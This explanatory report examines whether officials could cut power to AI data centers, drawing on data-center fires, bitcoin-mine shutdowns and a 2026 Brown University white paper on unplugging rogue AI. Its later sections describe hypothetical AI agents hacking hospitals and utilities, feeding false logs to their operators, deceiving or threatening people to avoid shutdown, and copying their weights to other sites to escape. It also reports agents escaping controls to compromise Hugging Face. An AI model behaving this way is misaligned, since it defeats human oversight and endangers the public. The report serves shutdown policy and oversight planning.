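The company planned to put batteries and power equipment in separate buildings where possible, and to install automatic extinguishing systems at every site that lacked them. An automatic system can spray water before anyone has cut the power, because nobody has to hold a hose near live equipment. Better fire protection may therefore make it less urgent to cut the power quickly during a fire, but it doesn't make the site any easier to turn off for another reason.

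### Rules since the fire

France is not known to have adopted a general rule since 2021 requiring data centers to have a main cut-off for emergency crews. French environmental safety law covers their generators, battery-charging rooms and some cooling equipment, but not the server rooms themselves. BEA-RI did not think data centers were dangerous enough to need full coverage, because even this fire had hurt nobody and done limited environmental damage. It suggested instead that France's cybersecurity agency consider fire safety when it certifies companies to host sensitive public data.

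In January 2024 the French Ministère de l'Intérieur issued the first edition of a guide on how fire crews can work safely around electricity. It may help crews at a data center, but it is operational guidance and not a building rule.

Regulators can still use their authority over batteries. In April 2023, a lithium battery room caught fire at a data center in Clichy, near Paris. According to Géorisques, a government website that publishes inspectors' findings, the prefect, the national government's local representative, ordered the data center to meet a list of requirements more than six months after the fire, and inspectors later returned to check compliance.

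American rules are in some ways stricter for houses than for data centers. Since its 2020 edition, the National Electrical Code has called for an outdoor disconnect at new one- and two-family homes, so that firefighters can cut the power without going inside. Solar panels on buildings keep producing electricity in daylight after the utility has cut the grid supply, so the code also requires a rapid-shutdown control that brings the wires leading away from the panels down to 30 volts or less within 30 seconds. Computer rooms often don't need an emergency power-off button, for example under the rules that apply at Abilene.

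For now, US fire crews depend heavily on the people who run the site. *Data centers are booming*, from the North American firefighters' union IAFF, stresses advance planning and close cooperation with on-site engineers and security staff. CTIF reports that strict security delayed firefighters in entering an Amazon data center in Ohio.

### How an AI shutdown would differ

The fire slowed the Strasbourg shutdown. Without the fire, staff could have walked to the substations and opened the switches themselves. People trying to stop an AI system would also have an easier goal than the firefighters, who needed every wire to be safe to spray with water. Disconnecting the servers would be enough to shut down the AI, even if the batteries stayed fully charged.

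But everyone at Strasbourg cooperated, and OVH's on-call electrical specialists helped the firefighters. An uncooperative operator could have left the generators ready to start, and the Virginia outages suggest that a site with enough diesel can run on them for days.

The site was also far smaller than an AI campus. BEA-RI reports that OVH declared 12.5 MW of generators there in 2016 and added more as the site grew. Each building at Abilene has about 103 MW of computing. Larger sites can also have batteries that last much longer. Those planned for Bowling Green could run at full power for up to two hours. If Strasbourg's batteries had lasted that long after the 1:50 cut, they could have kept equipment live until 3:50.

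The Strasbourg data center's main supply came from the grid, so the utility could cut both lines at a substation a safe distance away, but an off-grid campus has no such substation.

Even so, some AI campuses would be easier to turn off than OVH's much smaller site, because their owners chose to install fewer layers of backup, as Microsoft did at its Fairwater site in Atlanta.

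## Bitcoin mines with their own power plants in New York, Alberta and China

Governments that try to stop bitcoin mines usually face owners who want to keep them running, unlike at Strasbourg, where the owner wanted the power off as much as the firefighters did. A bitcoin mine is a building or a row of shipping containers full of computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles. Whoever solves a puzzle first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Electricity is the main running cost, so some miners set up beside power plants, or built their own, years before AI developers did.

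New York, Alberta and several Chinese provinces have tried to shut down Bitcoin mines with their own power plants. Sichuan gave its power companies two days to cut off 26 of them. New York fought one mine for more than three years but never stopped it.

### Greenidge: a refusal that never took effect

In 2016, Greenidge Generation bought a former coal plant on Seneca Lake in Dresden, New York. It converted the plant to natural gas, began selling electricity in 2017 and opened a full-scale bitcoin mine there in 2020. The plant can produce a little over 100 MW, and the mine has room for more than 20,000 computers, according to WRVO's *Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit* (2025). The site is export-only.

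A plant like this needs a Title V air permit, which comes up for renewal every five years. On June 30, 2022, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation refused to renew Greenidge's permit because it considered the plant's emissions inconsistent with New York's climate law. Greenidge could keep running, however, because under New York's administrative law a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its old permit until the agency has made a final decision and the deadline for challenging that decision in court has passed.

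Greenidge requested a hearing four weeks after the refusal, according to the final decision of the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2024). The case then went through these steps:

| Date | Event | Months since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The department's hearing judge finds the plant inconsistent with the climate law | 15 |
| May 8, 2024 | The department makes its refusal final | 22 |
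| November 14, 2024 | A state court overturns the refusal | 28 |
| November 7, 2025 | The state and Greenidge settle | 40 |

According to TheEnergyMag's *Court Sides with Greenidge, Invalidating DEC’s Denial of Bitcoin Mining Permit* (2024), Judge Vincent Dinolfo held that the department had the authority to refuse to renew the plant's permit but had made legal errors and acted arbitrarily in using that authority. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the permit, presented the ruling as a victory because it upheld the state's power to enforce the climate law. The department could still have issued a better-reasoned refusal, but it negotiated instead.

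The settlement gives Greenidge a new five-year permit. Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025) reports that the company must cut its permitted greenhouse gas emissions by 44% by 2030 and its actual emissions by 25%. The 44% cut may have little effect, because a plant that emits less than its permit allows can accept a lower limit without burning less gas. The 25% cut should require burning less gas, but Greenidge could do that by selling less power to the grid instead of mining less.

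The state's action had no known effect on mining in the 40 months between the refusal and the settlement. The first firm limit on actual emissions takes effect at least seven and a half years after the refusal. When it announced the deal, Greenidge said it could continue to operate "uninterrupted." The parties then dropped a remaining appeal, as the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* records.

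Greenidge used its grid connection to argue for staying open. The company says its agreement with New York's grid operator requires it to supply the grid every minute the plant runs. During the permit dispute, it argued that the state's reading of the climate law conflicted with the grid operator's federally approved rules, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The settlement came before an appeals court ruled.

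Stopping the mine would have been technically easy. Greenidge says it can cut back its mining within minutes when the grid needs more power.

Falling profits may now end the Bitcoin mining at Greenidge's Dresden plant, which the state could not stop. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) describes the mining business as caught in a "doom loop" and reports that Greenidge's private equity owner would have to give up control of the company to turn it toward AI. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that Greenidge has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and asked for 200 MW from the grid. If it gets that supply, the site will become grid-parallel, and the utility will be able to cut off its grid power.

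In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centers that use 50 MW or more. *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026) reports that by November, Vulcan was exploring a 14 MW AI facility at Dresden. That is far below the threshold, but with chips like those planned for Stargate Frontier, 14 MW of computing would still equal about 30,000 H100s.

### Link Global: orders to stop off-grid plants

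In Alberta, a regulator stopped a company's power plants. Link Global Technologies, based in Vancouver, had installed gas generators beside wells to run bitcoin-mining computers. Alberta law required the company to get approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission or qualify for an exemption, even though the plants weren't connected to the provincial grid.

To qualify, a plant had to be smaller than 10 MW and produce power only for its owner's use. It also had to comply with the noise rules, harm neither the environment nor the neighbors, and have any environmental approval it needed. Companies could decide for themselves whether they met these conditions. *Off-Grid Energy for Bitcoin Mines in Alberta* (Bankes, 2021) criticizes this arrangement for relying on a self-interested company to protect the public interest. Link Global never applied to the commission and later said it hadn't known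 the rules.

| Plant | Capacity | Started | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkwall | 3.5 MW | June 26, 2020 | About August 26, 2021 |
| Sturgeon County | 5 MW | August 27, 2020 | About August 26, 2021 |
| Westlock | 8.85 MW | March 10, 2021 | November 30, 2021 |

The Alberta Utilities Commission learned of the Sturgeon plant because people living nearby complained about the noise. On March 19, 2021, a week after its enforcement staff brought a case, the commission ordered Link Global to shut the plant down every night from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and to confirm in writing that it had done so. The commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2022) describes what happened after the order.

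Link Global took six days to comply fully, even though the plant had only four generators. Another company, MAGA Energy, ran the gas wells, and the generators burned nearly all the gas. MAGA warned that stopping all the generators at once could endanger its equipment, so Link Global turned off one on the first night and others over the following days. The companies found that the gas facility could not run without the generators, so they shut down both from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., three hours longer than the order required.

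A campus fed by a large pipeline would probably not have this problem, because the pipeline company could send the gas to other customers. A campus that took most of the output of nearby wells might have it, and in that case whoever ordered its generators to stop would also have to deal with the gas producer.

The commission found it hard to tell whether Link Global was complying. On March 20 the company emailed that the units would shut down that night. Two days later, enforcement staff passed on a neighbor's report that the plant was still running at night. The commission gave Link Global 12 hours to file a proper letter and sent inspectors. They visited on the afternoon of March 25 to see the plant running and returned at 9:45 p.m. to watch it shut down.

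Link Global did not file its written confirmation until April 8. The commission accepted that a safe shutdown had taken several days, but ruled that the company had violated the order by failing to report what it was doing.

On August 19 the commission ordered both the Sturgeon and Kirkwall plants to stop completely. Link Global had three days to report its progress and seven to confirm that it had finished. CoinDesk's *Link Global Faces $7.1M Fine From Alberta Utilities Regulator* (2021) reports that the plants ran without approval for 364 and 426 days. Counted from the plants' starting dates, both periods end on about August 26, when the letters confirming the shutdown were due. It is not known whether inspectors checked the plants this time.

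Link Global was also running a third plant, at Westlock, which was bigger than either of the others. The company had started it two days before the commission's staff filed their first case. Staff began investigating the plant about three weeks after the August order, when it had been running for six months. According to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Enforcement Report*, they accused the company of concealing the plant, but later agreed to treat the alleged concealment as relevant to the size of the penalty and not as a separate violation.

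Link Global, later renamed Green Block, shut down Westlock on November 30, after staff asked the Alberta Utilities Commission to order the shutdown, according to the commission's *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp* (2022). So the August order stopped 8.5 MW of generation within about a week, while another 8.85 MW ran for more than three months longer. All three plants have been shut since 2021, the commission said in a statement reported by Mugglehead.

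### A penalty long after the shutdown

The financial penalty came much later and played little part in stopping the plants. Enforcement staff had asked for about C$7 million, mostly to recover profits they thought Link Global had made from mining. The company replied that it had never mined bitcoin at its Alberta plants, and for more than a year it failed to produce audited accounts.

In December 2023 the two sides settled for a penalty of C$346,500 and up to C$60,000 in legal costs, Rocky Mountain Outlook reports. The company also agreed not to operate in Alberta again. The penalty was about two thirds of the C$520,100 in revenue from the power plants shown in the company's latest available records. Relative to the size of the business, it was therefore much larger than the maximum fine xAI faces at one violation a day.

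But the company was short of money. By March 2024 it still owed C$186,500 of the penalty, and the Alberta Utilities Commission refused to give it more time (*Decision on Application for Review and Variance of Decision 26379-D05-2023*, 2024).

In March 2022, Alberta's commission ended the exemption that had let companies start small plants for their own use without filing an application. The commission should now know about such a plant before it starts, provided the owner obeys the rule.

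A landowner can also get a mine removed. CTV News' *Alberta judge orders oil and gas company to shut down Bitcoin mine* reports that an Alberta court ordered Persist Oil and Gas to take all its equipment off leased land because an unauthorized mine there broke the lease. AI companies often rent their buildings too, as Oracle does at Abilene, but a landlord could stop a tenant this way only if the lease gave it grounds.

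### China: orders to the power companies

China's action in 2021 was much larger. In May the State Council, the national cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, which it considered a financial risk, and provincial authorities then carried it out. According to the technology blog DSHR (2021), Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan had already acted while miners in Sichuan still hoped their province would spare them because they used its abundant hydropower.

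In a joint notice on Friday, June 18, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau demanded that 26 suspected mines close by Sunday. According to Unlock Blockchain, drawing on a Reuters report, the agencies also told state electricity companies to look for other mines among their customers, cut off their power immediately and report the results by the following Friday.

The authorities had prepared for this earlier that month, when the energy bureau called in state power companies to find out how many mines they supplied. The first mines to lose power were the 26 on the list. They were the easiest to find because they had registered with the government and set up in approved industrial zones, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*.

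Officials inspected mines as well as relying on the power companies. A former miner told the news agency AFP that working groups came to make sure miners had shut down and removed their machines (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). Removing the machines made it harder to restart a mine quietly after the inspectors left.

The effect was visible within a day. Most miners join "pools," which combine their computing and share the rewards. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021) reported that three of the five largest pools had lost 10% to 22% of their computing since the order. Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline during one week in June, according to Fortune (2021).

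The Block expected the crackdown to work less well on mines that bought electricity from small private power plants, because the State Grid, the main government-owned network company, could not see how much power these mines used. Local officials tried to close this gap. CoinGeek reports that officials in Ya'an, a city in Sichuan, sent notices about power stations as well as mines, and that suppliers in the province had to stop serving miners by June 25.

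Some miners exploited the remaining gaps. In December 2021, CNBC interviewed one who had spread his machines over several sites and drew electricity directly from small sources off the main grid, such as dams.

### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates of where bitcoin mining takes place come from the University of Cambridge:

| Month | China's measured share of world mining |
|---|---|
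| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The Cambridge researchers doubted that mining in China had really stopped completely for two months and then returned almost overnight to more than a fifth of the world's total, as their figures indicated. They had data from only some of the pools, which recorded the internet addresses of the miners who connected to them. A miner in China could appear to be in another country by connecting through a server there. The researchers thought many miners in China had probably kept mining in secret and hid their location less carefully once they felt safer.

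Bitcoin's own software provides a check that does not depend on location. It adjusts the difficulty of the puzzles after every 2,016 blocks, with the aim of producing one block every ten minutes, or 2,016 in 14 days:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ days the last 2,016 blocks took)

If many computers disappear, blocks take longer and the difficulty falls. The 2,016 blocks that ended on July 3, 2021 took about 19.4 days, so the software cut the difficulty by 28%, the largest cut until then. Between mid-May and mid-July the difficulty fell by 45% in total.

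Nearly half the world's mining computers stopped, which is close to the share Cambridge had measured in China that April. Miners who only pretended to be abroad would not have caused this. The match is strong evidence that the orders worked at first, but it doesn't prove that every Chinese mine shut down, because the price of bitcoin also fell sharply that spring and some miners elsewhere may have switched off.

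By January 2022, mining difficulty was back above its May 2021 level, which meant that worldwide mining had recovered even though China had greatly reduced mining within its borders. Some of the recovery came from new machines, and some from Chinese miners who had moved to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan or resumed mining in secret.

### Why some shutdowns were faster

The authorities in these cases relied on different powers, and had different people carry out the shutdown:

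| | Greenidge | Link Global, Sturgeon and Kirkwall | Sichuan's 26 listed mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Refusal to renew an air permit | No approval to run a power plant | Government order to power companies |
| Who had to act | The owner | The owner | The electricity suppliers |
| Time allowed | Until the appeals ended | Stop immediately, confirm within 7 days | 2 days |
| Owner's response | Fought the refusal and kept running | Complied, but ran a third plant | Many shut down; some moved or hid |
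| Afterward | Still open, turning to AI | One plant moved, all three closed | Some mining returned in secret |

How quickly a plant could be shut down depended largely on whether it could keep running during the dispute. Greenidge had held a valid permit, so the law let it operate until the dispute ended. Link Global had never had an approval, so the commission could order it to stop at once. xAI's turbines, like Greenidge's plant, have kept running during the lawsuit over them.

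Sichuan was fastest partly because the government controlled the electricity companies and the mines had little chance to object beforehand. A democratic government could gain some of that speed by deciding in advance who may order a cutoff and holding the hearing afterward. Courts would still need a way to correct mistakes quickly, since some of Sichuan's 26 sites were only suspected of mining.

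Sichuan also did not need the miners to agree, whereas the commission in Alberta needed Link Global to turn off its own generators. If the company had refused, the commission could have gone to court to enforce its order, or perhaps looked for a way to stop the gas from the wells, but either would have taken longer than a week.

Orders that applied to a single site did little to stop operators from moving their computers elsewhere. CoinDesk reported that by October 2021 the Sturgeon plant had relocated and Link Global had filed paperwork to restart Kirkwall. A 2024 federal order against a Wyoming mine went further and required its owners to remove the equipment. But removal protects only the original site unless officials also track where the machines go.

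### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI campuses are much bigger than these mines. Link Global's three plants could produce about 17 MW together, while the permit for Stargate Frontier allows about 150 times as much. Greenidge's plant could power roughly one of Abilene's eight buildings. A regulator can inspect four generators in an afternoon, but confirming that 620 engines had stopped would take a large team or reliable instruments.

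However, a large campus is easier to find. Alberta's regulator did not know about an 8.85 MW plant for six months, and Sichuan told local officials to search for mines. Frontier has a public air permit, so nobody has to search for it. Small AI sites could still escape notice, and a 5 MW plant like the one in Sturgeon County could run the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s.

AI hardware is harder to move than mining computers. Mining computers work almost independently, and each needs little more than electricity, a fan and a modest internet connection. A company can truck them away in a shipping container. Processors for training AI need fast networks between them and often liquid cooling, so moving a large cluster could take many months and require a new building. Mining chips can do only one kind of calculation, so Greenidge will have to buy different machines to become an AI site.

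The AI model itself can move much faster than a mine, because it is a set of files. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

That is about 27 minutes. The recipient would still need enough suitable processors to run the copy, but a company with several data centers already has them. So cutting the power at one campus might stop an AI system for less time than Link Global took to turn off its second generator.

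Stopping AI computing also costs the owner much more. An efficient mining machine uses about 20 joules of electricity for every trillion guesses at a puzzle. One megawatt can therefore make 50 quadrillion guesses a second. At the end of 2025, miners earned about $40 a day for each quadrillion guesses per second:

50 × $40 = $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year

Thomas's estimate for AI computing is $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year, 14 to 16 times the figure for bitcoin mining. This helps explain why a struggling miner would want to switch to AI, and it means an AI company could afford a much longer legal fight than Greenidge's.

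AI companies also have more powerful allies. Greenidge could point to support from a local electricians' union and to the nearly 10% of local taxes it paid in Yates County, which may have helped it reach a settlement. The Defense Department has told a court that xAI's model is a matter of national security. Also, when a bitcoin mine closes, its customers do not lose a service they use every day, because bitcoin transactions continue on other machines.

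Bitcoin kept working after nearly half its computers stopped in 2021. Blocks arrived more slowly for a few weeks, until the software made mining less difficult. An AI system running in several data centers could also survive the loss of one campus, though it might run fewer copies or answer users more slowly. To stop it completely, officials would have to shut down every site that held a working copy, including any in other countries.

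## Could US officials have an AI's power cut? The 2026 Brown University study

US officials could not lawfully stop even one data center quickly by cutting its power, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Colgan, Bradley and colleagues published on October 28, 2026. Lead author Jeff Colgan, a political scientist, directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) described the problem as mainly legal, because grid rules do not account for the possible need to disconnect a large customer urgently over what its computers are doing.

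Colgan and colleagues ask when officials would want to cut the power, what could go wrong with an order to do so, and why current policy proposals do not solve the problem. They consider only US authorities and only data centers that run AI models, not those that train them. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

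The paper orders the possible responses to an out-of-control AI from first resort to last. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI's activity | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
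| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's landlord | Officials have to reach many companies, and their legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
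| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the earlier steps could fail: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

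If these four events were independent and each had a one in ten chance of happening, the chance of all four happening would be one in 10,000. But a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise shut it down. The paper is right to treat them as linked, though nobody knows how likely an AI is to succeed at this.

### A dangerous AI at a known address

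Colgan and colleagues say the case for cutting the power is strongest when the AI is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that officials can identify. If civilization were threatened, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In the study's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines, so it cannot shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials through the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

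The example explains well why the developer could not help, but it is less convincing about why the data center, as landlord, would refuse. Once investigators showed the landlord what was happening, it could switch off a few rented racks without cutting power to the rest of the building. Officials would need to compel a power cut only if the landlord also failed to act.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Officials might be unable to find the machines, as when Alberta's regulator failed for six months to find a bitcoin mine. On-site backup power could also keep the machines running, as it did for data centers during the Virginia outages. The paper also cites legal uncertainty and institutional hurdles, since no agency is clearly responsible for ordering such a shutdown.

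Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have not even made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or what would justify it. DW reports that one "kill switch" bill from July 2026 would have AI companies disable their own software and does not involve a physical switch.

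### An emergency power to keep electricity flowing

The most obvious federal authority to try is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In a war or an electricity emergency, the energy secretary can use it without notice or a hearing. It covers orders for "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy," but does not mention disconnecting anyone.

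The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads this authority broadly. Its paper *Federal Power Act* describes "broad discretion to require almost any change" to how the electricity system operates, as long as the change is temporary. The law also covers emergencies from "other causes," which might include an AI attack. But the causes the law names are all problems with supplying electricity, such as a surge in demand or a shortage of fuel. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so the secretary could not count on them to accept the broad reading.

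In 2026 the Energy Department used this authority on data centers without shutting them down. On May 18 it authorized the grid operator PJM to direct the use of backup generation (Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*, 2026). By July it had given PJM six such authorizations and issued a similar order for the Southwest Power Pool, whose grid reaches from Montana to Louisiana (Spotlight PA, 2026). The aim was to leave more power for households during a heat wave (Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026).

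These orders fit the law's wording because they require generation. As under the Texas law, a data center can comply without stopping its computers, so the orders would not force an AI to stop, as officials trying to stop one would want.

An order can remove a legal limit on how long the generators run. If an operator has to break an environmental rule to comply with a 202(c) order, this is not legally a violation, and citizen suits over it are barred. Microsoft might have avoided its $2.5 million fine for running on diesel in Virginia if the department had ordered it to do so. An order to xAI could protect the company from a lawsuit like the NAACP's over its turbines, for the hours the order covered. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the department can renew them.

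The secretary could use the authority to order "delivery" against a data center in one situation, when a co-located plant has a line to the grid. During a shortage, the secretary might order that plant to send its whole output to the grid, leaving none for the computers. Texas has imposed a similar condition on the Freestone data center. But the shortage would have to be real, and the data center could still switch to its backup generators.

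### The grid security emergency

Congress created a second emergency power in 2015, and its wording suits a shutdown better. After the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever "emergency measures" the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The order can apply to any owner, operator or user of that infrastructure. It lasts up to 15 days, and the president can extend it with a new declaration. The secretary could plausibly use this power to have a utility disconnect a data center.

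The definition of the emergency is much narrower. Under the U.S. Code, it must involve a physical attack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or "a malicious act using electronic communication," with significant adverse effects on the grid's reliability. Imminent danger of such an event is enough. The agent in the Brown example had broken into utilities, so its actions might qualify if it were about to interfere with the grid. An attack on hospitals alone would not qualify. A court might also have to decide whether software can commit a "malicious act" when no person meant any harm.

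The energy secretary is supposed to consult widely before issuing an order. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists industry groups, FERC, the nuclear regulator, and the governments of Canada and Mexico, among others. This need not cause much delay, because the secretary can skip consultations that are impractical in an urgent case.

### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with disconnection from the grid as a weak backstop. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side, if the government shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once, for up to 14 more. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the government must show that it is likely to win the case,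 that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor granting one.

The government first needs a law to sue under. In 2011, the Justice Department used laws against fraud and illegal interception to act against Coreflood, a criminal network of infected computers. It got a restraining order that let the government replace the criminals' servers and send the infected machines a command to stop the malicious program. The culprits were people, although the government did not know their names. The fraud law applies when "a person" is committing the fraud, so it might not cover an AI that has deceived the firm using it.

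A search warrant could be even quicker. In April 2009 the FBI raided a shared data center in Dallas during a telephone fraud investigation, shut it down and took customers' servers. About 50 businesses lost access to their data. One business that had nothing to do with the investigation asked a judge to order the immediate return of its servers, and the judge refused. The raid suggests that federal agents can lawfully stop computers like those in the Brown example within a day, without involving a utility.

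But to get a warrant, agents need probable cause to believe that the servers hold evidence of a crime or that someone used them to commit one. If investigators suspected human hackers, a judge would probably approve the warrant. If they were confident that an AI had acted on its own, they would have to tell the judge, and the law would be much less certain. A warrant also works better for a few racks than for a campus with hundreds of thousands of processors.

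The court order also has to bind the company that controls the power. An injunction binds the parties to the case, their employees and anyone knowingly working with them, so an order against a data center operator would not automatically require a utility to cut the power. The government could name the utility in the lawsuit or ask the judge to order the utility to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to make a telephone company help the FBI carry out surveillance, partly because the company was a regulated utility. The owner of a private power plant might argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

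### MineOne and other presidential powers

A president has ordered one computing site removed, but not under electricity law. In June 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where the military keeps nuclear missiles. It then set up a bitcoin mine on the land. On May 13, 2024, President Joe Biden ordered the owners to remove their equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120.

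Biden acted under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president block or reverse foreign purchases that threaten national security. CleanSpark, an American mining company, had agreed to buy MineOne's sites a few days before the order. It has since mined bitcoin in Cheyenne, so the order changed who owned the site without ending mining in the city.

Courts cannot review the president's findings in these cases, although a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the owner must have a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. That makes section 721 a strong power, but in MineOne's case the order came 23 months after the purchase. Section 721 also applies only when the danger comes from a foreign buyer, so SoftBank's role in Stargate would not let a president use it against a campus just because OpenAI's software was out of control.

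Other emergency powers have similar gaps. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. A 1934 communications law lets a president close communications facilities in a war or threat of war, which might help officials disconnect a site from the internet but not from its electricity. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct scarce materials and services toward national defense, so officials might try to use it to redirect a campus's gas or electricity. So far in 2026, officials have used the Act to expand the power supply. Trump issued two determinations under it in April, one for grid equipment and one for large energy projects, according to Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*.

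### Sites that make their own power

The Brown paper treats on-site power mainly as backup that keeps a data center running after a grid cutoff. An off-grid campus has no grid connection to cut, so the sixth step of the ladder does not apply. Officials would have to shut down the power plant or cut off its fuel, and federal electricity laws help them even less with that than with a grid cutoff.

Section 202(c) appears to cover these plants. Under the Energy Department's rules in the eCFR, it applies to any entity that owns or operates electricity generation, which would include VoltaGrid at Stargate Frontier. But the powers it lists would let the department require VoltaGrid to generate electricity, not to stop generating it.

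The grid security power mostly excludes off-grid plants because it protects the bulk-power system, which is the interconnected transmission network and the generators needed to keep it reliable. However, the law also covers electric infrastructure that serves a facility the energy secretary has designated as critical to national defense, provided the facility's owner does not own or run that infrastructure. If the secretary designated the Frontier data center, VoltaGrid's plant could fall under the law. xAI's Southaven plant probably could not, because xAI's subsidiary owns it. Even at Frontier, officials would have to argue that shutting the plant down protected the reliability of the electricity supply, which would be difficult if the plant was working normally.

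A president also has emergency powers over natural gas under a 1978 law, but only when a severe shortage threatens homes and other high-priority users. Like the Texas curtailment rules, these powers would not let officials single out a campus when gas was plentiful.

Ownership matters more at these sites than the paper's sequence of steps suggests. At Frontier, VoltaGrid runs the power plant and another company runs the data center, so officials could go to VoltaGrid if the data center's operator refused to act. At Southaven, xAI controls the AI, the computers and the plant. If xAI refused, the third, fourth and sixth steps would all fail.

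### Would officials wait for permission?

Officials who believed many lives were at risk might order a shutdown first and defend it in court later. The Energy Department has recently done this to keep power plants open. In May 2025, a week before the roughly 1,500 MW J.H. Campbell coal plant was due to close, the department ordered the Michigan utility that ran it to keep it open. *The President and the Power Grid* (2026), an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes this as the first time the department had used section 202(c) without a request from a utility, state or grid operator. Regulators had already decided the plant was not needed. The utility complied, rehiring workers and buying expensive coal, and lost more than $100 million within months while lawsuits continued.

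In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, but by then the government had held the mills for 55 days. A data center could likewise stay off for weeks if the courts left an order to cut its power in force while they considered it.

This objection weakens the paper's conclusion but does not refute it. The department told the Michigan utility to generate electricity, which the statute mentions. A utility told to cut off a paying customer would have more reason to ask for a court order first, because the customer could sue it for damages. Officials might also hesitate in the middle-range case that concerns Colgan and colleagues, where the harm is serious but the evidence is disputed. And someone at an off-grid plant would still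 have to carry out the order.

### Would the company do it voluntarily?

In most emergencies, the operator would probably cooperate. AI companies do not want their systems breaking into hospital computers, and they can stop software much more precisely than a utility can. OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after AI agents escaped their controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

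*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives a reason for doubt, citing the OpenAI board's attempt to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, which collapsed within days under pressure from employees and investors. The dispute shows how hard it can be for the people formally in charge to enforce a decision that hurts the company, though it was not about shutting down an AI. Shutting down a large AI site would also cost the company a lot of revenue and anger its customers.

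The landlord in the Brown example therefore seems likely to cooperate, since it would lose little by switching off the rented racks. Cooperation is less certain when the AI is a company's main product, especially if the military depends on it and the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

### What if the AI has already copied itself?

An AI copying itself to other machines is a harder problem, because neither a cooperative operator nor a better law would solve it. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can set itself up elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order.

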